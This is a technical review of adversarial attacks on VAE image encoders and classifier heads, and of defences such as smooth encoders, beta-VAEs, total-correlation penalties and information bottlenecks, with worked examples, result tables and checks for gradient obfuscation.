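When an image has more pixels, an attacker can change each one less. Suppose the margin is $m$ and each of $n$ pixels changes it by $c$ per unit of brightness. The gradient then has length $c\sqrt n$, so the smallest perturbation that closes the margin has an L2 norm of $m/(c\sqrt n)$ and an RMSD of $m/(cn)$. With four times as many pixels, the attacker needs a quarter of the change per pixel.

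This assumes that each additional pixel has as much influence as the existing ones, which is often false. For example, an image can be enlarged by replacing every pixel with a block of four. If the encoder first averages each block, each new pixel has a quarter of the influence of an original pixel. The required RMSD then stays the same, and the required L2 norm doubles. Extra pixels help the attacker only if they add new ways to influence the code.

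The data also show no simple relation between image size and resistance. In the scores of Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, averaged over all models and both attacks, MNIST has 47, SVHN 31 and CelebA 40, so the smallest images resisted most. CelebA scored highest only for attacks on the code, where its lead over MNIST, 49 to 47, is less than the margin of error, though their text calls it the hardest dataset. They suggest that MNIST's few pixels offset its simplicity, and that the complexity of faces offsets CelebA's many pixels. They did not test this by changing the resolution of one dataset, which would separate the effects of pixel count and complexity.

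### The background

An attacker can only brighten the pixels of a black background, where any grey speck is easy to see. The same specks would be hard to find on gravel or foliage. Perturbations are therefore hard to hide in digit images, even when their RMSD is moderate. This is especially true of the version of MNIST that Tabacof and colleagues used, in which every pixel of an unattacked image is either black or white, so any grey must come from the attack.

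The background also affects the size of the perturbation, because an attacker cannot darken black pixels or brighten pure white ones, while mid-grey pixels can change in both directions. Suppose that 80% of the pixels are black and that following the gradient would mean darkening half of them. The attacker then cannot use 40% of the image. If all pixels have the same influence, the usable part of the gradient is $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$ times as long as the whole, and the smallest L2 change needed grows by 29%.

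### The pair of classes

How similar two digits look is an unreliable guide to how hard it is to make the classifier mistake one for the other. Closing the top of an open 4 makes it look like a 9, while turning a 0 into a 1 requires removing most of the ink. Even if the encoder places similar-looking digits close together, the head can separate two similar digits along a sensitive direction and two dissimilar ones along an insensitive direction, or the reverse. The attacker can instead compute the linear estimate for each of the nine wrong labels and compare them.

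Kos and colleagues averaged their perturbation sizes over all pairs, so their results don't show which pairs received the most visible changes. Their success rates after the loop through the decoder are only indirect evidence. When code matching aimed at the average code of each digit, attacks on 1s succeeded at least 96% of the time for every target, while attacks on 0s succeeded between 11% and 65% of the time, depending on the target. All of these attacks used the same penalty weight, so the lower rates suggest that an attacker would have to accept more distortion when starting from a 0.

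### Perturbations that look like the target

Sometimes a perturbation is visible because it resembles the target. In one SVHN experiment, Kos and colleagues perturbed inputs to match the code of a single image of a 0 and displayed the first 12 results. Eleven of the reconstructions looked like zeros, but so did two of the perturbed inputs. Two more inputs could pass for either the original digit or a 0, depending on whether the viewer concentrated on the light or dark areas.

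If the picture now shows a 0, the label 0 is correct and the attacker hasn't fooled the model. Excluding the four doubtful images, at least seven of the 12 are clear successes. Twelve images are too few to estimate how common the problem is, since four in 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 65%.

Low contrast probably explains how perturbations with an average L2 norm of 2.80 can do this, even though that norm is only enough to turn two or three black pixels of a colour image white. If the strokes of a digit cover 150 pixels, or 450 colour values, an L2 norm of 2.80 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.13. This is far too little to draw a white digit on a black wall, but it can be enough in a photograph where the digit and the wall are almost equally bright. On MNIST, where strokes are white on black, a norm of 3.36 is equivalent to turning 11 black pixels white.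 That is enough to close the gap in some 4s, but not to draw a complete new digit.

The linear VAE suggests when to expect this resemblance. Exact code matching adds everything about the guide that the code records, so the perturbation looks like the guide. An attack through the head can instead use the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive. Real images hardly vary in these directions, so the perturbations should look more like noise. A non-linear encoder may give very different images the same code, so even with code matching the perturbation need not look like the target, as the attacks on NVAE show.

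### Telling the causes apart

A visible perturbation may mean that the encoder is robust, that the optimiser performed poorly or that the penalty was weak. A few tests that need little compute help distinguish these explanations.

An attacker can check for a loose penalty by shrinking the perturbation, without changing its direction, until the head no longer outputs the target label. In the example with $\lambda=0.001$, the head outputs the target label until the perturbation is down to 32% of its original size. If much of a perturbation can be removed this way, its visibility is weak evidence about the encoder. The attacker can then repeat the attack with a higher penalty weight, or with a margin loss whose gradient is zero once the target label has the highest score. For a fixed-radius attack, the equivalent check is to rerun the attack with successively smaller radii.

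If the perturbation doesn't shrink, the optimiser may still have followed a poor direction. When the linear estimate of its size is 0.4 and the attack needed 4, the optimiser may be at fault, although strong curvature could also explain the gap. Smaller steps, more iterations, new starting points or a different loss may find a smaller perturbation. Another test, which needs no gradients, is to blend the original image gradually into a picture of the target class until the head first outputs the target label. If the attack's perturbation is larger than the change made by this blend, the attack has missed a smaller perturbation that works.

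Robustness becomes the best explanation when several different attacks need perturbations of about the same size and the linear estimate is close to that size. However, a gradient close to zero makes the estimate large whether the encoder is truly insensitive or only flat at that one point. Computing the estimate at several nearby images helps to tell these cases apart. One can also apply the smallest successful perturbation and measure how far the code moves per unit of pixel change. If it moves far, the encoder is sensitive and the head's boundary is far away; if it moves little, the encoder is insensitive in that direction. None of this proves robustness, since every attack might have missed the same small perturbation. DRAW would have seemed highly resistant if Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues had run only the attack on the code.

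Finally, people who have not seen the originals should label the perturbed images. If they choose the target label for an image, that image doesn't count as an adversarial example.

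## Why are ordinary VAE encoders easy to push, and can training make them resist?

An ordinary VAE's training objective depends only on what the encoder outputs at the training images. An attacked image is close to ordinary images but is not one of them, so the objective does not prevent the encoder from giving it a completely different code. *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument and proposes extending training to inputs near the data. On coloured digits, this method raised accuracy under an untargeted attack from 0% to 87%. On photographs of faces, the gains are real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

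### What the ELBO leaves open

Averaged over a dataset, the ELBO equals the following expression plus a constant:

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(x)\,q_\phi(z\mid x)\ \|\ p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $N$ training images probability $1/N$ and every other image probability zero. The encoder's output at $x$ affects the objective only through a term multiplied by $\hat\pi(x)$, so wherever $\hat\pi(x)$ is zero, the encoder could output anything without changing the objective.

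Cemgil and colleagues illustrate this with a VAE small enough to draw. Its inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to $N_x$, its codes are the whole numbers from 1 to $N_z$, and both sets lie on a circle so that there are no edges. The encoder is a table. For each input $i$, it stores a preferred position $\mu_i$ on the circle of codes and a spread $\sigma_i$:

$$q(z=j\mid x=i)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma_i}\cos 2\pi\big(\mu_i-\tfrac{j}{N_z}\big)\Big)$$

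The decoder is a similar table. The model was trained on a random sample of inputs, and the encoder's entries for inputs outside the sample kept their random starting values. Suppose the sample contains 3 and 5 but not 4. The gradient with respect to $\mu_4$ is then zero throughout training, so $\mu_4$ stays where it started. If that was on the far side of the circle from $\mu_3$, changing the input from 3 to 4, the smallest possible change, moves the code as far as it can go.

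The decoder, in contrast, was smooth. The encoder spreads each input over a range of neighbouring codes, and the decoder has to rebuild the same input from all of them, so neighbouring codes get similar reconstructions. A VAE can therefore generate convincing images and still have an erratic encoder.

A table is an extreme case because each entry can change without affecting the others. In a neural network, all inputs share the same weights, so training on 3 and 5 also changes the output at 4. The example proves that the ELBO permits an erratic encoder, but not that every trained network has one. A linear encoder, for instance, can't behave this way because its gain has a fixed upper limit. Attacks on real encoders work, which is evidence that those encoders do behave erratically.

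Cemgil and colleagues give further evidence in their paper on the autoencoding VAE. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit with an ordinary VAE, the picture drifted away from the original. If the encoder correctly inverted the decoder, it would map an image the decoder had just generated back to roughly the code that produced it.

### Training on the worst neighbour

The smooth encoder adds one artificial neighbour for each training image. A training step runs as follows.

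1. Encode the training image $x_a$, which gives a mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$.
2. Run PGD to find the image $x_b$ within a chosen radius of $x_a$ whose code distribution differs most from that of $x_a$. This search uses no labels.
3. Encode $x_b$, which gives $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$.
4. Draw a code from the distribution for $x_a$, decode it, and compute the reconstruction error against $x_a$.
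5. Update the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, the departure of both code distributions from the prior, and the distance between the two distributions.

The distance is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. For the normal distributions of a VAE, its basic form is

$$W_2^2=\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|_2^2+\|\sigma_a-\sigma_b\|_2^2$$

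If the two means differ by 0.3 in one coordinate and the standard deviations there are 0.1 and 0.2, the squared distance is $0.09+0.01=0.10$. Training uses a variant of this distance with an added entropy term, and a weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly training pulls the two codes together.

Adding attacked images to the training set would teach the VAE to generate them too. Cemgil and colleagues avoid this by never having the decoder reconstruct $x_b$. This leaves the decoder's part of the objective unchanged, and the full objective remains a valid lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$. They also tried random neighbours instead of the worst ones, which takes much less compute but helped only a little.

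The training should protect against both targeted and untargeted attacks, because the search in step 2 maximises movement in the code space. An attacker who wants the label 9 has to move the image's code, and if every image within the radius gets nearly the same code, the attacker can't reach any other label. This protection isn't guaranteed, however, because PGD may miss the worst neighbour.

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, point out a weakness of measuring movement by plain distance. An encoder could divide all its codes by ten, which would also divide every distance by ten, and the head could multiply its weights by ten to compensate. The attack would then work exactly as before. In a smooth encoder, the prior and entropy terms make this expensive, because they penalize very small standard deviations. Nguyen and colleagues instead measure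 movement by the KL divergence, which doesn't change when the means and standard deviations shrink together, and prove a bound that holds for any head trained later:

$$\text{loss under attack}\ \le\ \text{clean loss}+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z\mid x')\big)\Big]}$$

The maximum runs over all images $x'$ within the radius, $M$ is the largest loss the head can incur on one image, and the head's prediction is an average over random codes. With $M=3$ and an average worst-case divergence of 0.02, an attack can add at most 0.30 to the loss. At a divergence of 2, the bound allows an increase of 3, which is the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

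Even the favourable case gives a weak guarantee about labels. A misclassified image has a probability of at most ½ for its correct label, so its loss is at least 0.69. If the clean loss is 0.1, the bound of 0.4 allows an error rate of up to 58%. The success rate of attacks that aim for a particular label has the same upper limit.

### Training on the decoder's own images

Searching for the worst neighbour at every step is slow. The autoencoding VAE replaces the search with images that the decoder produces.

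1. Encode a training image and draw a code $z$.
2. Decode $z$ to get a new image $\tilde x$, and treat it as fixed, so that no gradient flows back into the decoder through it.
3. Encode $\tilde x$, which gives a distribution over a code $z'$.
4. Update the weights to maximise the usual ELBO plus a reward for agreement between $z'$ and $z$.

The agreement term models each coordinate of $z'$ as normally distributed with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. In their main experiments, Cemgil and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.975, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22. If $z$ is 1 in some coordinate, the code of the redrawn image should then lie within about 0.22 of 0.975. At $\rho=0$ the two codes would be independent. Robustness was highest when $\rho$ was close to 1. A further term rewards the encoder for keeping its distribution over $z'$ wide.

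The redrawn images differ slightly from the training images, so the encoder now learns what to output at many inputs that the ELBO leaves out. But these inputs are all images the decoder can produce. A noise-like perturbation takes the image outside that set, to inputs the objective does not address directly. Cemgil and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for such inputs, so one has to test whether the smoothness extends to them.

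A variant can repair an existing VAE without its training data. It draws codes from the prior, decodes them into artificial training images, and then applies the same method with the decoder frozen.

### Results on coloured digits

Both papers use the protocol described earlier, with a frozen encoder and a linear head. Colour-MNIST consists of MNIST digits, each in one of seven colours. The autoencoding-VAE paper used codes of 64 numbers and an untargeted PGD attack with 40 iterations and 10 restarts. The next table shows the percentage of images on which the attack failed to change the digit label at each L∞ radius, along with two measures of the downsides. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

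| Encoder | Radius 0 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Training time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1 | 12.44 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4 | 13.01 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4 | 11.72 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5 | 15.46 |
| Repaired VAE | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 12.44 |
| Autoencoding VAE and smooth encoder at 0.2 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 4.7 | 13.89 |

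The smooth encoder trained at 0.2 resisted best at that radius. The one trained at 0.1 lost nearly all its resistance when the attacker doubled the radius. This shows that PGD can obtain working gradients from a smooth encoder, so the high figures at smaller radii are unlikely to come from gradient obfuscation alone.

The autoencoding VAE's accuracy declined more gradually, although its training used neither a radius nor an attack. It took only 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary VAE and classified clean digits better, but its generated images were the worst in the table. Reconstruction error differed by less than 1% between the best and worst encoders. Combining the two methods improved accuracy at radius 0.1 but reduced it from 87.3% to 79.8% at radius 0.2.

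If PGD came close to the strongest possible attack, these accuracies also limit how often targeted attacks can succeed. At radius 0.2, an attacker could then make the classifier assign any one target label to at most about 45% of the images when it reads the autoencoding VAE, and 13% when it reads the better smooth encoder. Neither paper ran a targeted attack on the digits. In the smooth-encoder paper, Cemgil and colleagues evaluate with 100 iterations and 10 restarts, and report that weaker attacks, such as 50 iterations without restarts, typically left accuracy much higher.

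Digits are also an easy case for this kind of defence. Most of their pixel values are close to 0 or 1, so an encoder that rounded each one to 0 or 1 would cancel any change below 0.5 while losing almost nothing about the digit. Photographs carry much of their information in small differences in brightness, so an encoder that ignores small changes also ignores part of the picture.

### Faces, and a classifier that ignores them

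On CelebA, the same group trained a separate linear head for each of 17 attributes, such as whether the person is bald or smiling. Each attribute has only two labels, so an untargeted attack on a correctly classified face is also a targeted one.

The following results are for a radius of 0.1. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack and then with one.

| Attribute | Ordinary VAE | Autoencoding VAE | Smooth encoder, 5 search steps |
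|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.9 → 2.1 | 97.9 → 85.2 | 97.9 → 72.0 |
| Moustache | 94.9 → 0.7 | 96.1 → 91.5 | 95.0 → 69.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.4 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 68.9 | 95.9 → 20.3 |
| Smiling | 87.7 → 0.4 | 77.7 → 3.6 | 87.0 → 3.1 |
| Lipstick | 84.5 → 0.0 | 81.0 → 7.3 | 83.9 → 2.0 |

With the autoencoding VAE, the attack changed the label of about 13% of the faces that the baldness head had classified correctly, and about 95% of those that the smiling head had. (The paper's complete results, which seem to come from a separate run, put the two accuracies under attack at 83.9% and 3.0%.)

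Part of this contrast has nothing to do with the encoder. A classifier that labels every picture "not bald" is immune to every attack, and its accuracy is the share of faces that aren't bald. It beats the 85.2% in the table if fewer than 14.8% of the faces are bald, which is very likely among photographs of celebrities. The classifier heads on all the encoders the paper compares score between 97.4% and 97.9% on clean faces, as one would expect if they did little better than this constant classifier.

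In the complete results, the autoencoding VAE's accuracy under attack fell below 50% on nine of the 17 attributes, including smiling, lipstick, gender and four kinds of hair. A classifier that ignored the image and always gave the more common of the two labels would have done better on those nine, because it is right at least half the time whatever the attacker does.

A rare attribute is harder for an attack to add because the head's score for it starts lower. If 2% of faces have an attribute, a head with no evidence either way should give it a log-odds score of $\ln(0.02/0.98)\approx-3.9$. If half of them have it, the score should be 0. An attack that raises the score by 3 then changes a typical face's label for the common attribute but not for the rare one, even if the encoder is equally sensitive in both cases.

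But rarity can't explain the whole result. The ordinary VAE's baldness head had the same advantage, and its accuracy still fell to 2.1%, so the new training must have reduced how far an attacker can move the score. Accuracy is therefore meaningful for comparing encoders on the same attribute, but mostly not for comparing attributes. If 20 of 1,000 people are bald, an attacker who made the head miss every one of them would lower the overall accuracy by only two points. Reporting accuracy separately for faces with and without the attribute would remove this problem.

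The autoencoding VAE's robustness came with lower clean accuracy on the attributes that are hard to defend. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 77.7% for smiling and, in the complete results, from 87.6% to 82.6% for gender. Training took 2.2 times as long as for an ordinary VAE. Cemgil and colleagues write that image quality suffered in all their experiments, but on faces the autoencoding VAE's FID was 97.92, slightly better than the ordinary VAE's 99.86. Only its reconstruction error was worse, by about 1%.

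The earlier smooth encoder, which used 20 search steps per training image, kept 86.5% on baldness and took 7.8 times as long to train. It seems about as good as the autoencoding VAE, but its figure comes from the earlier paper, where the attack ran for 100 iterations. The attack on the autoencoding VAE ran for only 20.

The smooth-encoder paper also shows what successful attacks look like. To make the ordinary VAE's head predict a moustache, the attacker added a pattern with no visible structure. To get the same prediction with the smooth encoder, the attacker had to draw something like a beard on the face, and the reconstruction showed a man with a beard and moustache. This is a single example, but it fits the linear VAE of the previous section. Once an encoder has lost its most sensitive directions, the attacker has to change the image along directions in which real images vary.

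### Wider and flatter codes

Reweighting terms already in the ELBO can also make an encoder smoother, and doesn't require generating neighbours. The simplest version is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL penalty by a constant $\beta$ above 1.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, explain why this should help. They call a VAE $r$-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction, which varies with the encoder's random draw, is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of the original one. They then show that this holds for every perturbation whose L2 norm is below a margin of at least

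$$R\ \ge\ \frac{\min_i\sigma_i(x)\ \Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu(x)\|_F}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction stays within $r$ when nobody attacks, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, and $\|J_\mu\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives of the mean code with respect to the pixels. The result relies on a linear approximation of the encoder and is exact only where the encoder is locally linear.

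With a smallest standard deviation of 0.1, a $p$ of 0.975 and a Jacobian norm of 2, the margin is $0.1\times1.96/2\approx0.098$. Doubling the noise and halving the Jacobian norm would quadruple the margin if $p$ stayed the same, but $p$ eventually falls as the noise grows. If the noise is so large that the reconstruction strays beyond $r$ half the time without any attack, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and the margin is zero.

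A higher $\beta$ changes both quantities in ways that make the attack harder. Camuto and colleagues prove that the best encoder for a β-VAE is proportional to $p(z)\,p_\theta(x\mid z)^{1/\beta}$, which widens towards the prior as $\beta$ grows. In their MNIST experiments, the encoder's noise rose with $\beta$ and its Jacobian norm fell.

In the linear VAE, using $\beta$ is equivalent to assuming a pixel noise variance of $\beta v$ instead of $v$. With $v=0.01$, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 reduces the encoder's largest possible gain from 5 to 2.5. But the encoder then also treats every direction with a variance below 0.04 as noise and leaves it out of the code. If the classifier head relied on one of those directions to tell two classes apart, it can no longer do so.

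The theorem concerns reconstructions from random codes, and the paper's untargeted attacks were designed to damage the reconstruction as much as possible. The noise in the numerator does not protect a classifier head that reads the mean code, though the smaller Jacobian could still help.

Kuzina and colleagues tested β-VAEs on pictures of clothing, using targeted code matching with a perturbation norm of at most 1. As $\beta$ rose to 10, the attack moved the codes less. But the reconstructions of the attacked images still resembled the target more than the original, and the perturbations were no more visible than at lower $\beta$.

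These findings fit together if the space of codes has shrunk. The KL penalty, which limits how much information about the image the code can hold, fell from 15.1 to 3.9 nats (natural-log units of information) between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=10$. Identifying one of ten kinds of clothing already takes $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats. When the codes of different garments lie closer together relative to the encoder's noise, an attacker doesn't have to move a code as far to reach another garment's code. The distance the code moves is therefore a poor measure of robustness across different values of $\beta$. Kuzina and colleagues didn't test a classifier, so the effect on labels is unknown.

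### Removing gaps between codes, and adding layers

*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* uses a more selective penalty. Average the encoder's distributions over all training images and call the result $q(z)$. Its total correlation is

$$\mathrm{TC}=\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\ \Big\|\ \prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

which is zero when the code coordinates are independent of each other. Suppose that half the images have the code $(-1,-1)$ and half have $(1,1)$. Each coordinate takes both values equally often, so independence would require codes at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ too. The total correlation is $\ln2\approx0.69$, and it can fall to zero only if images fill those two gaps or the coordinates change in some other way. An attacker can exploit such gaps, as described earlier. A β-VAE also closes them, but it does so by pushing every image's distribution towards the same prior. The total-correlation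 penalty acts only on the average and therefore preserved more detail in the reconstructions.

The paper's strongest model, the Seatbelt-VAE, applies the penalty to a VAE with several layers of codes. Its decoder reads every layer, and the penalty acts on the top one. The penalty did not help a plain chain of layers, in which the decoder reads only the lowest layer. The paper suggests that an attacker of such a chain needs to control only that layer.

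At the highest penalties, the loss that remained after a code-matching attack was about ten million times larger than before. This number is hard to interpret because it is a KL divergence, which also grows when the target's code is more precise, even if the gap between the codes stays the same. The negative log-likelihood of the target image after decoding, which rises as the reconstruction matches the target less well, only about doubled.

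The downstream tests are easier to interpret. A small head was trained on the codes, and each image was then attacked by matching its code to that of an image with a different label, with a penalty weight of 1.

| Dataset and encoder | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% |
| SVHN, total-correlation penalty | 69% | 46% |
| SVHN, Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% |
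| CIFAR-10, ordinary VAE | 57% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, total-correlation penalty | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, Seatbelt-VAE | 48% | 39% |

The Seatbelt-VAE was better on house numbers, both with and without the attack. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was nine points lower, and its classifier head misclassified most attacked images.

Every attack had a target, but the paper reports only accuracy. On SVHN with the Seatbelt-VAE, the attack hit its target on at most 43% of images, and the actual share might be far lower. A more serious limitation is that the attack never used the head. It tried to match an entire code, which can take a much larger perturbation than crossing one boundary (about ten times as large in the earlier linear example), and a fixed penalty weight may stop the optimiser long before it finds a match. An attack through the head might therefore succeed on many images where this one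 failed.

Depth alone offers little protection. Kuzina and colleagues successfully attacked an NVAE, which has many more layers than the Seatbelt-VAE but no total-correlation penalty. Their result is consistent with the claim that depth and the penalty together help.

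## Do compression, random sampling or a check by the decoder stop the attack?

Smooth training limits how far a small change to the image can move the code. Other defences limit how much information the code can hold, add random noise to it, or use the decoder to check the classifier's answer. All of them stop many attacks that weren't designed to overcome them. Stronger attacks removed most of the apparent benefit of compression, and noise mainly means that a reliable attack needs somewhat more computation. One decoder check withstood a white-box targeted attack, but its designers ran that test and used only one form of attack.

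### Limiting what the code can hold

The variational information bottleneck aims to maximise

$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X)$$

where $X$ is the image, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the code. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a neural encoder both quantities are intractable, so Alemi and colleagues replace them with bounds. This gives the training loss introduced earlier, which adds $\beta$ times a KL term to the head's cross-entropy. The average of the KL term over the images can never be smaller than $I(Z;X)$, so keeping it low caps the information that the code holds about the image.

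The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that information. When it is close to zero, training shrinks the encoder's noise until the code is almost a fixed function of the image. On MNIST, classification worked best when the KL term was between about 10 and 100 bits. When $\beta$ increased above roughly 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because the code held less than the $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

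The bottleneck limits how much information reaches the head, but not which pixels it comes from, so a small, peculiar change in the pixels can still get through, despite the hope that compression would block it. A 3.3-bit code can represent any digit, including the wrong one, so the attacker only has to change what the code conveys, not add information to it.

### Zeros into ones, photographs into soccer balls

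Alemi and colleagues tested this with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on an MNIST classifier with a 256-number code and a single linear layer as its head. They first tried to turn the first ten zeros of the test set into ones, because these two digits look least alike to people. Small perturbations fooled an ordinary network. With a reasonably large $\beta$, the attack often failed within the allowed number of iterations, and when it succeeded it needed a larger perturbation. As $\beta$ increased, the L2 and L∞ norms of the perturbation grew relative to those needed against the ordinary network, while the number of changed pixels fell. The curves showing this growth are based on only ten images of one digit, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how fast the norms grow with $\beta$.

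A second experiment assigned each of the first 1,000 test images a random wrong label as its target. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%, while bottleneck models kept significantly more accuracy over a broad range of $\beta$. The results are reported as accuracy, not as the share of attacks that produced the target label.

The ImageNet experiment used a pre-trained classifier, Inception ResNet V2, instead of training an encoder on pixels. A bottleneck and a head were trained on the classifier's 1,536 final features. With $\beta=0.01$ the code held about 45 bits per image, and clean accuracy was 80.12%, close to the original network's 80.4%. The attack's target was "soccer ball", and it was tried on 30 photographs that the bottleneck network had classified correctly. The other two networks were attacked on nearly the same set.

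| Network | Share labelled "soccer ball" | Mean L2 norm | RMSD | Mean L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 100% | 14.43 | 0.028 | 0.44 |
| New layers without a bottleneck | 100% | 6.45 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| New layers with a bottleneck | 57% (17 of 30) | 43.27 | 0.084 | 0.92 |

(The RMSD follows from the image size, 299 by 299 pixels with three colours.) Attacking the bottleneck network took nearly seven times as much distortion as attacking its closest counterpart, but only three times as much as attacking the original classifier. The attack changed the label of all 30 images, so accuracy was zero. The only resistance was that 13 images got a wrong label other than the target. The other 17 (57%) got the target label, a rate with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points because there were so few images.

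These failures may not measure robustness. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it could turn the photograph into a picture of a soccer ball. The 13 misses therefore show only that the optimiser did not find a solution in the time it had. Alemi and colleagues also found that untargeted attacks on MNIST were easier to resist than targeted ones, which is impossible for ideal attacks, as explained earlier.

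A third oddity is that much of the resistance on MNIST remained when $\beta$ was as low as $10^{-11}$, where there is practically no compression. Alemi and colleagues suggest that their combination of encoder and head behaves roughly like a quadratic classifier, which can be more robust than a linear one. Poor gradients would explain all three observations.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

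Gradient obfuscation makes a model look robust because the attack can't obtain useful gradients, although adversarial images exist. A saturated encoder is the simplest example. Suppose that an image has one pixel $x$, that its code is

$$z=\tanh\big(100\,(x-0.5)\big)$$

and that the head outputs the current label if $z$ is positive and the target label if it is negative. At $x=0.65$ the code is $\tanh(15)$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed derivative, $100(1-z^2)$, is then exactly zero. PGD with a radius of 0.2 that starts from this image never moves, and the tester records a failed attack. Yet darkening the pixel by just over 0.15 gives the target label.

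Random starting points reveal the problem. The allowed interval runs from 0.45 to 0.85. Below about 0.59, either the computed derivative is non-zero or the label is already wrong, so a random start succeeds about 35% of the time. The same classifier therefore appears to keep 65% accuracy when the attack uses one start per image, but only about 1% when it uses ten.

The head can saturate as well. The gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy with respect to the logits is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. If the correct label's logit leads by 20, this factor is about $2\times10^{-9}$. A targeted attack on the same image does not have this problem, because the cross-entropy for the target label is steepest when that label's probability is close to zero. A margin loss avoids the problem for both kinds of attack because it works directly on the logits.

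A noisy encoder obstructs the attack because each random draw gives a different gradient. Averaging over draws largely removes this obstacle. Alemi and colleagues averaged the head's probabilities over 12 draws, both in the attack and in the final check. Switching the noise off had no noticeable effect on their results, so noise at test time can't explain the resistance they measured.

Noise has one real effect, which is that the attacker must move the code further to succeed reliably. Suppose that a single code coordinate decides the label, with the boundary at zero, and that the encoder's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A perturbation that moves the mean code exactly to the boundary produces the target label half the time. For a success rate of 97.7%, the attacker has to move the mean 1.0 beyond the boundary. However, the noise also causes clean images near the boundary to be misclassified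 sometimes. If the system averages over many draws to avoid those errors, the attacker no longer needs most of the extra distance.

A tester can look for several signs of obfuscation:

- Accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds restarts or iterations.
- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one at the same radius.
- Accuracy stays above chance at a radius that lets the attacker erase the image. With pixels from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey.
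- An attack with no size limit fails.
- An undefended network also appears robust under the same attack.
- Random perturbations, or perturbations computed on a different network, succeed where the gradient attack fails.

Failing any of these tests shows that the measured accuracy is too high, but not what the true accuracy is. Passing all of them doesn't prove that a model is robust.

### The bottleneck re-evaluated

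*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues, 2021) applied checks of this kind to bottleneck classifiers. All of its attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

Korshunova and colleagues repeated the original set-up on MNIST and again found large gains under the one-step sign attack. Some of these gains could not reflect real robustness. At a radius of 0.5, the attacker can make every image grey, yet bottleneck models kept more than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. They then ran PGD with 40 steps at a radius of 0.2 against models with $\beta=0.01$, and accuracy fell to zero as they added restarts. At a radius of 0.1, with enough restarts, the bottleneck models were less robust than an ordinary undefended network.

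On CIFAR-10 they also tested the conditional entropy bottleneck. This variant pulls each code towards a distribution for its own label, rather than towards one prior shared by all codes. Earlier work had reported that such models withstood PGD better than networks trained on adversarial images. But when PGD ran for 20 steps from a single start, even some undefended networks beat 45.8%, the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a network trained on adversarial images. An undefended network should not do this, so the attack was evidently failing.

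Korshunova and colleagues therefore ran a sequence of stronger attacks:

1. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, on the cross-entropy, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
2. AutoPGD on a loss built from differences between logits, again with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
3. MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong labels one by one, using a margin loss, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

The undefended networks dropped to 0% accuracy. The accuracy of the bottleneck models varied widely with the training seed, and the most robust one kept 15.8%, compared with more than 90% on clean images. By the bound given earlier, an attacker aiming for a specific label could succeed against even this model on at least 9% of all image-target pairs. The actual targeted success rate could be much higher, but the paper doesn't report it.

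The best model's loss surface was mostly flat around several test images, as one would expect if the cross-entropy gives PGD little gradient to follow. Part of the remaining 15.8% may therefore also be a failure of the attack. Korshunova and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the robustness of bottleneck models, but call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks improve robustness over an undefended network. Some of the CIFAR-10 models did significantly better than the undefended ones under the strongest attack, and the researchers could not explain why others did not.

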